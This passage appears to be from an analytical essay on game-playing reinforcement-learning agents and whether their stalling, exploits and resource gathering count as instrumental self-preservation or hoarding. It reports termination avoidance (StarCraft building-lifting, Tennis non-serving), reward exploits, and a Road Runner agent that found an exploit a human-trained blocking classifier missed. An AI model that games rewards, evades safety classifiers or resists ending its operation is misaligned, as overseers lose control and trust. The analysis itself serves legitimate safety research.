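| Hiders that locked ramps | Staying out of sight | Paid through the outcome |
| Armies and land gathered by the Generals.io agent | The result only | Paid through the outcome |
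| OpenAI Five's gold and denies | Gold, denies and enemy losses, as well as winning | Mixed |
| AlphaStar's extra workers | Winning, plus separate objectives for individual agents | Mixed |

Only the outcome group can support a claim about instrumental behaviour without further experiments on the reward. Even there, the label rules out just one rival explanation, that the agent is rewarded directly for the behaviour. The behaviour could still be a leftover habit that never helped, or the rules of the game could make gathering so valuable that any competent player would do it. For a mixed case, the most useful experiment is to retrain the agent without the direct rewards and count the behaviour again.

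## Working out what the end of a game is worth to the agent

A reader who knows an agent's reward function can often predict, without watching it play, whether it will stall. The reader compares the agent's expected return if the game ends normally with its expected return if it keeps the game from ending. Training tends to favour stalling when that has the higher expected return, whether or not the agent has anything like a wish to survive.

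### Losing, drawing and waiting

Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If the agent plays on, it wins with probability p and otherwise loses. Leaving discounting aside for the moment, playing on is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Running out the clock for a draw is worth 0, so stalling is better than playing on whenever p, the agent's probability of winning if it plays on, is below one half. At p = 0.3, for example, playing on has an expected value of −0.4.

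Stalling rarely works every time. If it brings a draw with probability s and a loss otherwise, it is worth s − 1, which beats playing on when s is greater than 2p, where p is the chance of winning by playing on. An agent with one chance in ten of winning should therefore stall if stalling works more than one time in five, and an agent with no chance of winning should stall if there is any chance it will work.

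The threshold depends on the reward for a draw. If a win is worth w, a draw d and a loss l, a guaranteed draw beats playing on when p, the probability of winning, is below (d − l)/(w − l). Under football's league points (3, 1 and 0), the threshold is one third. If a draw counts the same as a loss, the threshold is zero and stalling for a draw gains nothing.

Discounting gives a losing agent a second reason to wait. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss worth −1 counts as only −0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about −0.007, if it comes 500 steps later. Stalling can therefore increase the agent's return even in a game with no draws or time limit. If an agent could end the game immediately with a 49% chance of winning and a 51% chance of losing, its expected return would be −0.02, which is worse than a certain loss 500 steps later.

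Discounting has the opposite effect on an agent that is ahead, as in the hut game, where a later win was worth less. The same policy may therefore hurry when it is winning and prolong the game when it is losing. Average episode length can hide this difference, so anyone measuring termination avoidance should separate the games the agent was winning from those it was losing.

### A small reward for every step

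Some agents also receive a constant reward, c, on every step until the episode ends. Over an episode of T steps this adds

c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

or simply cT when γ is 1. Adding the same number to every option usually leaves a choice unchanged, but here a longer episode collects the number more often. A positive c makes long episodes more attractive and a negative c makes short ones more attractive. Only where all episodes have the same length, as in hide-and-seek, does the constant make no difference.

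In the hut game, with its limit of twenty turns and no discounting, even a tenth of a point per turn changes which results are best:

| Result | No extra reward | +0.1 per turn | −0.1 per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win on turn 6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Win on turn 20 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Draw on turn 20 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Lose on turn 6 | −1 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

With the positive constant, a draw on turn twenty earns a higher return than a win on turn six. If the constant is negative, a quick loss earns more than a draw, so an agent that cannot win does best to let its opponent win quickly. An observer might describe the first agent as clinging to life and the second as suicidal, although the designer changed only the sign of a small constant.

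### The StarCraft agent that lifted its buildings

The agent that Vinyals and colleagues trained on wins, ties and losses closely fits the calculation for draws. It played one-on-one games on a single map, Abyssal Reef, against the easiest of StarCraft II's ten built-in opponents, which follow hand-written rules. Both sides played Terran, a faction whose buildings can take off and move. If both players still had buildings after 30 minutes, the episode ended in a tie.

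None of the agents ever won, so p was about 0 and playing on was worth about −1. Lifting the buildings out of range could therefore raise the return even if it worked only occasionally.

The agents may have benefited from delaying a loss as well as from the tie. They acted about three times a second, so 500 steps took less than three minutes. If the discount factor was 0.99, staying alive for three more minutes would have removed nearly all of the penalty, even if the game still ended in a loss. Retraining the agents with a game that reaches 30 minutes counted as a loss could separate the two explanations. If they still lifted their buildings, the delay would be the likelier reason.

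The researchers ran 100 training runs for each method, with different settings, and reported the best. When no agent wins, the one that ties most often has the best average result, so choosing the top run favors stalling. They describe the lifting in two sentences and don't report how many games were tied or how many other runs learned to do it. The case shows that training on outcomes can produce termination avoidance, but not how often it does.

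### Refusing to serve in Atari Tennis

Stalling is much easier in the Atari game Tennis, because the game waits for the player to serve. The player must press the fire button to start each point and gets no reward until then, according to the documentation of the Farama Foundation, which maintains software for training agents on Atari games. A program that does nothing therefore scores 0.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports results for two kinds of agent trained on 60 Atari games, with episodes that lasted at most five minutes. In Tennis, the agent that used Sarsa(λ) with hand-designed descriptions of the screen averaged −0.1 after both 10 million and 200 million frames. DQN, a neural-network method, averaged −23.9, about what a player would score by losing every point of a 6–0 set.

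Machado and colleagues explain that random play in Tennis loses points more often than it wins them, so many simpler agents learn that "staying put" is best in the short term. The score of −0.1 fits this explanation. Evenly matched tennis could also produce a score near zero, but the average barely varied across 24 training runs, and it would probably have varied more if the agent had been playing real matches.

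DQN would have gained about 24 points by never serving, yet it kept playing and losing. An agent may still fail to learn the behaviour that the calculation shows would score higher. The common claim that Atari agents avoid playing Tennis is true of only one of the two methods compared here.

A program that does nothing is a useful control for an agent that stalls. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the benchmark, compared its learning agents with an agent that repeats a single action throughout the episode. If a trained agent scores no better than a program that does nothing, we can explain its stalling without assuming that it plans.

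A two-player version of Tennis changes the incentive by penalizing delay. According to the Farama Foundation, a player who does not serve within three seconds loses a point and the timer restarts, which stops either side from stalling indefinitely. A player who refused to serve for five minutes would lose 100 points, far more than from losing every rally.

Cautious play can be mistaken for stalling. *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025) describes an agent in a simulated tennis game that answered 93–95% of serves with a safe blocked return and rarely approached the net. The paper calls this a "safety-first" survival policy and traces it partly to a reward that punished early point losses more heavily than missed chances to attack. But the agent won nearly all its matches, so it was avoiding lost points rather than stalling. An observer who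 looked only at its style could easily group it with the StarCraft agent.

### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

In the Atari game Road Runner, a bird flees a coyote and earns points for eating seed and for knocking the coyote out. A trained agent kills itself at the end of level 1. According to the public list, it does this to avoid losing in level 2, but another account is that it does this to play level 1 again.

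*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) supports the second version. It describes a known exploit in which dying at a precise moment sends the agent back to repeat part of level 1. The agent earns more points there than it would on level 2, which takes a long time to master. In this explanation, the agent avoids level 2 only because it would earn fewer points there, not because it might lose.

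An agent can sometimes score more by deliberately losing a life. In a made-up example, the repeated stretch of level 1 is worth 3,000 points and each life on level 2 is worth 500. An agent that reaches the end of level 1 with two lives can take both to level 2 and earn 1,000. If it loses one life to replay the stretch and takes the other to level 2, it earns 3,500.

The death in this example uses up a life but doesn't end the episode, so the agent is not strictly seeking termination. Murphy's program treated Bub's early lives in Bubble Bobble similarly. Neither case is self-destructive, because the character comes back.

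Saunders and colleagues were trying to train an agent that never lost a life on level 1. A person watched it for about four and a half hours and blocked fatal moves, and then a classifier trained on that person's decisions took over and blocked the usual exploit. After 16 million frames, however, the agent found another exploit, which was to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The classifier apparently failed to recognise the danger in such an unusual position. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the classifier's training data, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

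The death rate alone would not have revealed the new exploit, because it had already spiked a few times earlier in the run. Reward fell during those earlier spikes, so Saunders and colleagues treated them as ordinary failures. Comparing the death rate with reward works for other games too. An agent that dies more often while its return rises may be gaining more reward from dying than it loses, but if its return falls, it is probably playing badly.

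### Who decides that a lost life is the end

Researchers can change what a death is worth to the agent without changing how the game is scored. Machado and colleagues report that DQN's original developers ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life, but let test episodes run until the game was over.

If an agent has three lives and can expect 100 points from each, it can still expect 200 points after losing the first. Treating a lost life as the end of the episode during training leaves out those 200 points, which makes death seem much worse than it is. It should also remove the incentive for the Road Runner exploit, because the points from replaying level 1 would fall in a separate episode and could not reward the decision to die.

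*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) acknowledges that ending a training episode whenever the agent loses a life helps it learn to avoid death, but objects that this builds knowledge of particular games into a test of general learning. *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021) warns that an agent trained this way may learn only not to die, instead of learning to collect rewards. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because earlier work had found that ending them at each lost life could harm performance. An Atari agent that guards its lives may therefore have learned to do so because its trainers ended the episode whenever it lost one.

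### Imitators that will not finish

A reward that is always positive has much the same effect as rewarding an agent merely for continuing, which few designers set out to do. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this problem in adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's recorded actions. A second network, the discriminator, gives each action a score D between 0 and 1, with higher scores for actions more like the expert's. The agent's reward depends on D.

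Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Under both, the agent receives 0 after the episode ends. An agent trained with the first therefore tends to prolong the episode to collect more rewards, while one trained with the second tends to end it early to avoid further penalties. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these tendencies survival bias and termination bias.

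Kostrikov and colleagues work through a task with a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes straight to the goal, but an agent can also step back from the middle to the start. With the positive formula, a well-trained discriminator would give about 0.3 for the first step, 0.48 for the step to the goal and almost nothing for stepping back. With a discount factor of 0.99, copying the expert earns 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.48, or about 0.77. Going back once before finishing earns about 1.06. If those rewards stayed fixed, an agent that kept stepping back and never finished would earn about 15. The reward is meant to teach imitation, but the agent earns more by avoiding the goal than by copying the expert.

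They then tested how well an agent could do with a positive reward and no imitation. In Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot, they used an untrained discriminator that gave 0.5 for every action, so the robot earned the same positive reward at each step. It reached a score of around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. The robot learned a good part of the task from a constant reward for continuing, because hopping requires staying upright.

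The same formula failed on a task that required speed. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few frames as possible, and it did not learn to do so even with 600 human demonstrations. Another method, AIRL, had the opposite problem because its rewards can be negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert and gives mostly penalties, so agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. Unlike the agent in Road Runner, these agents are actually seeking termination.

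Kostrikov and colleagues propose letting the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends. If experts finish the task, that state gains value. *Addressing reward bias* points out that an episode can have several endings, only some of which complete the task, and that a single learned value for "finished" does not distinguish between them. For example, it would not separate a StarCraft win from a loss.

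### When the clock only belongs to the training

A time limit can be part of a game's rules, or researchers can add one so that the agent restarts more often and sees more varied situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that confusing the two kinds of limit changes what agents learn.

Many training methods update the value of a position using the agent's own prediction for the next one, a practice called bootstrapping. The target for the update is

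r + γv(s′)

where r is the reward just received and v(s′) is the predicted return from the next position. At a real ending nothing follows, so the target is only r. Pardo and colleagues describe it as a common mistake to drop the second term at an artificial time limit too.

Suppose a losing agent reaches the training time limit, and its next position has a predicted return of −0.9. With r = 0 and γ = 0.99, bootstrapping gives a target of −0.89, which still reflects the coming loss. Treating the cut-off as the end of the game gives a target of 0, as if the agent had avoided the loss. The agent can then learn to stall for a draw that doesn't exist in the game's rules. For the StarCraft tie, however, 0 was the right value because the environment did declare a tie at 30 minutes.

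In their own experiments with Hopper, where the robot earned a bonus for each step it stayed up, the treatment of time changed how it dealt with falling:

- Without discounting and without information about the time left, it learned to stay in one place and collect at least the bonus.
- When it could see how much of its 300 steps remained, it hopped forward and threw itself ahead at the last moment to gain distance, since a fall after the limit cost nothing.
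- When the researchers bootstrapped at the time limit, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, even though its training episodes had lasted only 200.

The driving task in the same paper shows how an agent's caution can depend on the time remaining. A car waits in a queue and earns a reward of 1 only for reaching an exit. At each step, waiting has a 50% chance of moving it forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so, but also a 10% chance of causing a crash that ends the episode. One slot from the exit, with plenty of time and little discounting, waiting succeeds almost certainly, while repeated overtaking succeeds about 89% of the time. With only one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting 50%. Running out of time and crashing are both worth 0, so there is no reason to avoid the risk of a crash once waiting is unlikely to get the car to the exit in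 time. The agents that could observe the time remaining learned to adjust their risks to it.

It may be hard to find out how a particular experiment handled its time limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits in simulated walking tasks, and remarks that researchers often overlook this or leave it undocumented. When it is undocumented, the training code may be the only place to check. The length of the limit also matters. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* argues for a cap of 30 minutes, because in some games, such as Kangaroo, an agent can loop indefinitely without reaching an end.

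### Whether stalling is self-preservation

The StarCraft agent avoided a result worth −1, not the end of the episode itself. A win would also have ended the episode, and the agent's reward favored winning. The end of an episode did not harm the agent in any other way, since the same network went on to play and learn from the next game. On this reading, "self-preservation" is a misleading name for the agent's behavior, which was to make the best of a lost position.

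Saying that an agent stalled "only" for the reward does not answer people who worry about instrumental convergence, because their argument does not require a separate desire to survive. Omohundro's chess robot stays on in order to play chess, and Bostrom's argument does not depend on a desire to live. An agent that received no reward for survival, but learned to stay in the game because losing would reduce its total reward, is a small example of the mechanism they describe.

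The reply is right about the mechanism, but the general thesis also requires that avoidance benefit the agent under a wide range of goals. An agent gains from avoiding an ending when it expects more value from continuing than from the ending. This is true of the chess robot, because each further game has some value to it and being off has none, much like an agent with a positive reward on every step. It is not true of an imitator facing a run of penalties, or of a hut player that loses a tenth of a point per turn. Because researchers choose the rewards in these games, a collection of stalling cases cannot show how often the condition would hold elsewhere. The theorems on avoiding shutdown address that problem more directly, though they have their own conditions.

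The StarCraft agent could also learn from losing, because it played many games and training could use each loss to improve its later play. A machine that is switched off for good has no later episode in which to do better. To resist, it would have to predict the shutdown, as Murphy's program predicted the end of its Tetris game by searching ahead, or carry over behaviour it had learned from endings that were not permanent.

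A fairly simple experiment could test for such a habit. Researchers could train an agent on wins and losses, let it learn in a separate, neutral task that pressing a button ends the task with a reward of 0, and then add the button to the game. An agent that tracks outcomes should press the button when it is losing and ignore it when it is winning. An agent that had learned to avoid endings in general would ignore the button even in a hopeless position, where pressing it would earn 0 instead of −1.

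## Comparing what an agent gathers with what winning requires

In the hut game, three logs are enough to win if every throw hits. If only three in four throws hit, and the opponent is too slow to matter, an agent that chops and throws three logs wins 42% of the time. A fourth log raises this to 74%, a fifth to 90% and a sixth to 96%. An observer who thought three logs were enough would say the agent hoarded the other three, although each one made a win more likely.

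Against a faster opponent, gathering the same logs could lose the agent the game, because the opponent throws while the agent chops. The amount gathered should therefore be compared with the amount that gives the agent its best chance of winning against the opponents it faces. W(n) is the probability of winning when the agent gathers n units and plays as well as it can with them. The amount winning requires is the smallest n that maximizes W(n). Gathering up to that amount is sound investment, even if it looks odd, and gathering more is hoarding.

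People who judge these cases usually compare what the agent gathers with what human players customarily gather, rather than with what winning requires. Human custom is an estimate of the best amount, and probably a good one where experts have spent years on a game. But those experts arrived at it by playing other people at human speed, and an agent may face different opponents and have different skills. AlphaStar, which built more workers than commentators thought sensible, is the best-known case in which the two comparisons may give different answers.

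### What an extra worker earns

A standard StarCraft II base has eight patches of minerals, the main resource for buying units and buildings. Workers carry the minerals back to the base, and only one can mine a patch at a time. Two workers can share a patch because one can mine while the other travels. A third often has to wait or look for another patch.

A player who posted as PiousFlea (2010) measured the effect. Up to two workers per patch, each worker adds 39 to 45 minerals per minute on the game's clock. Three workers per patch bring in about 102 between them, and a fourth adds nothing. For a base with eight patches, that gives:

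| Workers on minerals | Minerals per minute | Added by one more worker |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 336 | 42 |
| 16 | 672 | 18 |
| 22 | 780 | 18 |
| 24 | 816 | 0 |

The figure of 18 is an average over the 17th to 24th workers. Some players' measurements suggest that the 17th and 18th add nearly as much as the 16th, and that later ones add much less.

Players usually aim for 16 workers on minerals at each base and send any others to a new base, where each can add 42 instead of 18. In *When did they change mining?*, a thread on the forum of the game's publisher, Blizzard, players give 16 as the norm and 24 as the ceiling, and one adds that a later expansion left the numbers unchanged. Overbuilding workers means going well past 16 when the minerals spent on the extra workers could have bought something else, even though those workers may still earn something.

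### A raid on the workers

AlphaStar's agents played as Protoss, a faction whose workers are called Probes. In December 2018 they beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. When the games became public the following month, commentators questioned AlphaStar's mineral lines crowded with Probes, its attacks on defenders who held the high ground, and its large numbers of Disruptors, whose blasts sometimes hit its own army.

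In a January 2019 post, DeepMind presented the extra workers more favourably, as a way of "gaining economic strength" that emerged later in the league's training. The same sentence describes another strategy from that stage, sacrificing two Oracles, a flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers. So at least some agents in the league were raiding each other's economies. This suggests that spare workers could replace those lost in raids, a benefit the income table leaves out.

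If a raid kills six of a base's 16 workers, income falls from 672 to 420 minerals per minute, a cut of 37.5%. According to Altered Gamer's *Starcraft 2 Probe Guide*, a Probe costs 50 minerals and takes 17 seconds to build. Replacing all six one at a time therefore takes 102 seconds and uses 300 minerals, and the base loses about 250 more in mining during that time.

If the base has 22 workers instead, the same raid leaves 16, which is still fully staffed by the players' own standard, and income falls from 780 to 672 minerals per minute. The six spare Probes cost 300 minerals in advance and took up six of the 200 places the game allows for a player's forces. Together they also earned about 108 minerals per minute, so they would have recovered their cost in just under three minutes even without an attack.

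The calculation that favors the spare workers leaves out everything else the player could have bought. Six workers at a new base would earn 252 minerals per minute, though the base costs minerals and needs defending. With six fewer workers and a few more soldiers, the player might have stopped the raid or won the game before it happened. Counting minerals can show that a surplus has a plausible use, but showing that it was the best use requires measuring its effect on the chance of winning.

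That effect also depends on the opponent. If the league's agents raided often, 22 workers could have been the right number in training but too many against people who raid less. An agent that kept this habit against MaNa would then be overbuilding, even though the habit made sense in the league.

### Whether the wins vindicate the workers

AlphaStar's record of winning all ten games does not show that its economy was right, because a player with good enough control of its army can win despite some waste elsewhere. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues acknowledge in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that the agents in those matches were a preliminary version that did not have to move a camera around the map and faced looser limits on how often they could act. Many spectators put the wins down to AlphaStar's precise handling of its units in several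 places at once.

DeepMind disagreed, concluding that better decisions had won the games. It pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional, and that a new version with a camera was almost as strong in internal tests. MaNa then beat a prototype of the camera version in an exhibition match, although that prototype had trained for only seven days. Neither side's evidence shows how much the workers contributed, because a good army can produce the same 10–0 result with a good or a bad economy.

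Whether professionals copied the practice would also be weak evidence, and accounts of it conflict. Some followers of the game expected extra workers to catch on. Nearly two years later, one of them wrote that in the 1,003 games played since then in the GSL, a leading Korean tournament, nobody had overbuilt workers as protection against raids. Players had overbuilt for other reasons, such as being trapped in their base or preparing to move workers to a new one. Recordings show how many workers a player built but not why, so adoption is hard to count. Even if professionals had firmly rejected the practice, that would show only that they considered it a mistake in games between people.

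### How much came from people

AlphaStar's reward gives no simple answer either, because the reward was only one of several influences on its behaviour. The training that Vinyals and colleagues describe in the *Grandmaster* paper had five parts:

1. The agents first learned to imitate people, from 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22%. The researchers then refined this on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players.
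2. In reinforcement learning, an agent received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting.
3. The main agents also received rewards for following a strategy sampled from human games, including the order in which a person had built the first 20 units and buildings. Each type of extra reward was active a quarter of the time.
4. A penalty grew as an agent's choices moved away from those of the imitating policy.
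5. Agents trained in a league against current and past competitors. Some of these, called exploiters, trained specifically to find weaknesses.

Human influence, the obvious confound, probably doesn't explain the extra workers, because it would mostly have favored fewer. If skilled players stop near 16 workers, then imitation, the build-order rewards and the penalty would all have discouraged building more. The build-order rewards also barely applied to workers built later in the game. One part covered only the first 20 things built, and another compared which kinds of unit appeared during the game, so a twentieth Probe would not have affected that comparison.

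Imitation could still explain the surplus if the people in the recordings built too many workers. Players in the top 22% are far from professional standard, and a player who is slow to open a new base can easily end up with too many workers at the old one. One test would be to count the workers the agent builds after imitation but before any reinforcement learning. DeepMind's account suggests that the agent started building extra workers later, as the league went on, but the company published no such count.

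The separate objectives that DeepMind gave individual agents in the early version are a more serious confound, since an agent rewarded for building more of a particular unit might have built a larger economy to produce it. The agents of December 2018 may also have inherited habits from training that nobody has described. DeepMind's October 2019 post lists as a change from earlier work that the new league began only with agents trained on human games, and not with agents left over from past experiments. It is also unclear how much of the later training method applied to the 2018 agents. The January post mentions imitation, the league and a technique for keeping one policy close to another, but no rewards for human build orders.

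The league complicates the comparison in a different way. It determines which opponents an agent learns to beat, though it does not reward the agent for having workers. If exploiters had learned to attack an undefended mineral line, spare workers would become more valuable to the agents they attacked.

Like the reward in the undiscounted hut game, AlphaStar's reward did not penalize a surplus. But its opponents could attack, and spending 300 minerals on workers left 300 fewer for the army it needed to defend itself. Competition can therefore discourage a surplus even without a discount, but only if the surplus is large enough to lose games.

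In a smaller setup, the researchers trained an agent without the human influence. Its rating was 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method and 418 for the easiest built-in opponent. An agent that weak is little evidence of how many workers a strong player needs.

### Counting workers and limiting them

Vinyals and colleagues chart how many of each unit the Protoss agents built as the later league progressed, but they omitted workers to keep the chart readable. DeepMind released recordings of all eleven games against TLO and MaNa and of the later version's online games. From these, anyone could count the Probes at each base minute by minute and note whether the agent was about to open a new base.

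Counting the agent's workers would show how many more it builds than human players usually do. To find how many more it builds than winning requires, researchers would have to cap it at 16 workers per base, then 18, 20 and so on, and have it play the same opponents under each cap. If the win rate rises up to 22, the extra workers helped the agent win. If the win rate is the same at 16 and 22, the extra workers would seem to be a harmless leftover that training gave the agent no incentive to drop. If the agent wins more often with 16, building the extra workers was a mistake.

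The differences could be small. To detect a gap of two percentage points in a win rate near 50% with reasonable confidence, the researchers would need roughly 10,000 games under each limit. That is a lot for a person with a desktop computer, but the later AlphaStar training ran 16,000 games at once for every agent. A harder problem is that an agent used to 22 workers may play badly when suddenly restricted to 16, even if 16 are enough. Training the agent under each limit before the test would reduce this problem, but it would take much more computation.

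In some games, an easier partial check is to compare how long a purchase takes to replace the resources spent on it with how much of the game remains. In Generals.io, a castle takes 80 to 100 turns to replace the army units spent capturing it, so one captured 30 turns before the end of a game can't have replaced them. The castle may have helped in another way, such as by blocking a route, and the agent can't know exactly when the game will end. But if an agent keeps capturing castles in games it is about to win, an observer has good reason to suspect hoarding.

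### Agents that invest too little

Building extra workers seems less likely to be an automatic result of training, because some agents never learned to do it. In the 2017 mini-game from Vinyals and colleagues, which rewarded only income, just one network design produced an agent that learned to add workers, and its average score of 3,978 was about 53% of the top-ranked player's.

The best agents with the other two designs averaged 3,356 and 3,351. For comparison, the researchers also generated many random networks without training them, and the highest-scoring one averaged 2,318. An untrained network could therefore earn most of what the trained agents earned, and learning to invest in workers added less than a fifth to the score of the next-best design. Agents trained on the game's running score got stuck in the same way.

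The likely reason is that investment uses up resources before it brings in more. A new worker takes 50 minerals at once, and the agent recovers them only if it also sends the worker to mine and leaves it there. An agent that acts three times a second and explores more or less at random will rarely do all of this in the right order.

Simplifying the actions makes a large difference. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *TSTARBOTS*, gave an agent called TStarBot1 a menu of 165 ready-made actions, such as producing a worker or building a new base. Hand-written rules handled details such as where to place a building. The agent learned from scratch, without imitating human games, and its only rewards were +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. It trained against built-in opponents of varying difficulty, including some that cheat by harvesting faster than the rules allow. The better of the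 agent's two versions beat the hardest built-in opponent in 81% of games.

TStarBot1 learned both to invest heavily in its economy and to attack with almost no investment, under the same outcome reward. Sun and colleagues report that it tended to build three or four bases to boost its economy, and sometimes delayed its first attack until it had a strong army. It also learned to attack as early as possible with a handful of units, which is apparently how it won every informal test against a rule-based program from the same project.

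TStarBot1 is cleaner evidence than AlphaStar that agents learn to acquire resources because resources help them win. It had no reward for gathering minerals, no preferred unit assigned to it and no human games to learn from. But its menu of actions made expansion easy to discover, and it trained against so narrow a range of opponents that people who recognised its early rush could beat it consistently. The researchers also don't report how often it would have won with only two bases, so it may have needed the third and fourth. That would not weaken the case for instrumental learning, because the instrumental account predicts that an agent will gather resources it needs. A useless surplus would need another explanation, such as habit or error.

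### Giving territory away in Go

In Go, two players place stones on a board and score points for the territory they control. The player with more points at the end wins. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's best players in 2016 and 2017. When it was ahead, it often gave up points that a human expert would have kept, and won by a small margin. It won its first game against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest margin possible.

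AlphaGo received the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by fifty, so extra territory had value only if it made winning more likely. Suppose the program is ahead and has two moves. A quiet move gives it a 98% chance of winning, by 2 points on average. An ambitious one gives it a 95% chance, by 15 points on average. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expected reward is 0.96 for the quiet move and 0.90 for the ambitious one, so the program plays the quiet move and gives up an average of 13 points of winning margin for a safer result.

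People who use Go programs to study their own games found such moves unhelpful, because a program that has stopped playing for points can't show them the best way to finish. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019, adds a term for the margin of victory. In a simplified version where each point of margin is worth 0.01, the quiet move is worth 0.98 and the ambitious one 1.05, so the program now prefers the ambitious move. KataGo's actual term counts for less than the result and flattens out as the margin grows, so that the program does not risk a won game for a few more points.

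AlphaGo and AlphaStar both began by imitating people and then trained to win. AlphaGo learned to take less territory than human experts would, while AlphaStar learned to build more workers. They probably differ because the resources do different things. In StarCraft II, minerals buy armies and more workers, and spare workers can absorb a raid, so having more of both can keep raising the chance of winning for quite a while. Territory in Go doesn't produce anything, and once a player has enough to win, the remaining risk comes from fighting for more.

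This limits the claim that agents will always want more resources. It does not refute Omohundro or Bostrom, since both treated resources as valuable because they are useful. AlphaGo kept trying to raise its chance of winning by the last few percent, but in Go that meant giving up territory. This runs against the argument that an agent with a modest goal will gather resources forever because it can never be completely certain of success. If AlphaGo had been trained to maximize its margin of victory instead, it would have tried to win every point, and its pursuit of territory would have reflected the scoring rule.

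## How hide-and-seek agents learned to lock tools away

Hiders have little use for a ramp themselves, so locking one helps them mainly by keeping it from the seekers. This makes the hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues easier to interpret than AlphaStar's extra workers, because it doesn't require working out how many locked ramps a good player should have. It is harder to show why the hiders learned to lock ramps, and the explanation depends on the rules of the game and on what the seekers had already learned.

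### The arena and its rules

The game takes place in a physics simulator, on a square 18 metres across with randomly placed walls and rooms. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps and three to nine boxes, at least three of which are elongated.

The agents are spheres that can move or turn, grab the nearest object so that it moves with them, and lock an object in place. They can combine these actions at every step, but they can grab or lock only objects that are close by and in front of them. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so a ramp locked by a hider stays in place unless a hider unlocks it.

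The preparation phase takes up the first 96 of the 240 steps (40%). Over the remaining 144, a hider team scores 144 points if it stays out of sight throughout and −144 if it is constantly in view. The penalty for straying too far outside the square is −10. The reward does not depend on touching boxes or ramps.

The reward does directly encourage one kind of denial, because hiders earn points when the seekers can't see them. Locking a ramp helps only indirectly. It earns no points during the preparation phase, and it can earn them later only if it keeps a seeker out of a shelter.

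### How a lock gets credit before any reward arrives

If a hider locks a ramp on step 20, the first reward comes 77 steps later. To credit the action before then, the training method bootstraps from a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward. An action's immediate credit is its reward plus the critic's discounted prediction after the action, minus the critic's prediction before it.

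Suppose the critic predicts a return of 40 before a hider locks a ramp and 60 afterwards. With no immediate reward and the experiment's discount factor of 0.998, the credit for locking is 0 + 0.998 × 60 − 40, or about 19.9. This makes locking more likely even though no seeker has moved yet. Later rewards also count directly towards the credit, but the method's settings shrink them so fast that a reward 80 steps away keeps only about 1% of its weight. The hider therefore learns mostly from the critic, which has already been trained to predict higher returns when ramps are locked.

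During training, the critic receives information about the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agent. When Baker and colleagues restricted the critic to the agent's own observations, the agents never progressed beyond ramp use with the same amount of compute. This fits the explanation above, since the critic would estimate the value of having locked a ramp less accurately once the ramp was out of view.

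In the main experiment, a single network controls both teams, and its observations indicate which side it is playing. The same network therefore learned to climb ramps as a seeker and to lock them as a hider. All six stages also appeared when the researchers trained a separate network for each agent, though they took more games, so the hiders did not need to share a network with the seekers to learn to lock ramps.

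### Six stages of strategy

Each new strategy paid off because of something the other team had learned to do:

| Stage | Total episodes | What made it pay |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Seekers earn points for seeing hiders, who earn points for staying out of sight |
| Building shelters from locked boxes | About 25 million | Seekers chase hiders who are in the open |
| Using ramps to get into shelters | About 100 million | Hiders sit behind walls, where chasing can't reach them |
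| Moving ramps to the edge and locking them | About 110 million | Seekers carry ramps to the shelters |
| "Surfing" on boxes | By 380 million | Hiders have locked the ramps far from the shelters |
| Locking all unused boxes | Later still | Seekers ride boxes into the shelters |

The episode counts are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, agents trained with the default settings reach ramp locking after 132 million episodes, which took 34 hours.

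Seekers needed another 75 million episodes after the first shelters to learn to use ramps, but hiders needed only about 10 million more to learn to defend against them. The hiders probably learned faster because they already knew how to move and lock boxes and only had to do the same with ramps. Seekers had to learn a longer sequence: take a ramp to the right wall, climb it and jump in.

The lock stops seekers from moving a ramp but not from climbing it. Seekers could still use a ramp locked beside a shelter, so the hiders first drag it to the edge of the play area. Seekers eventually learned to bring a box to the locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and ride the box to the shelter, using a quirk in how the simulator handles movement. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage, and OpenAI wrote that the team hadn't known its environment supported some of the six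 strategies.

The hiders responded by locking every box they didn't need before building a shelter, which took more time. Their average reward kept falling even after they learned to do this, probably because teams of one or two often couldn't lock all the boxes before the seekers started moving.

### When locking a ramp is worth the time

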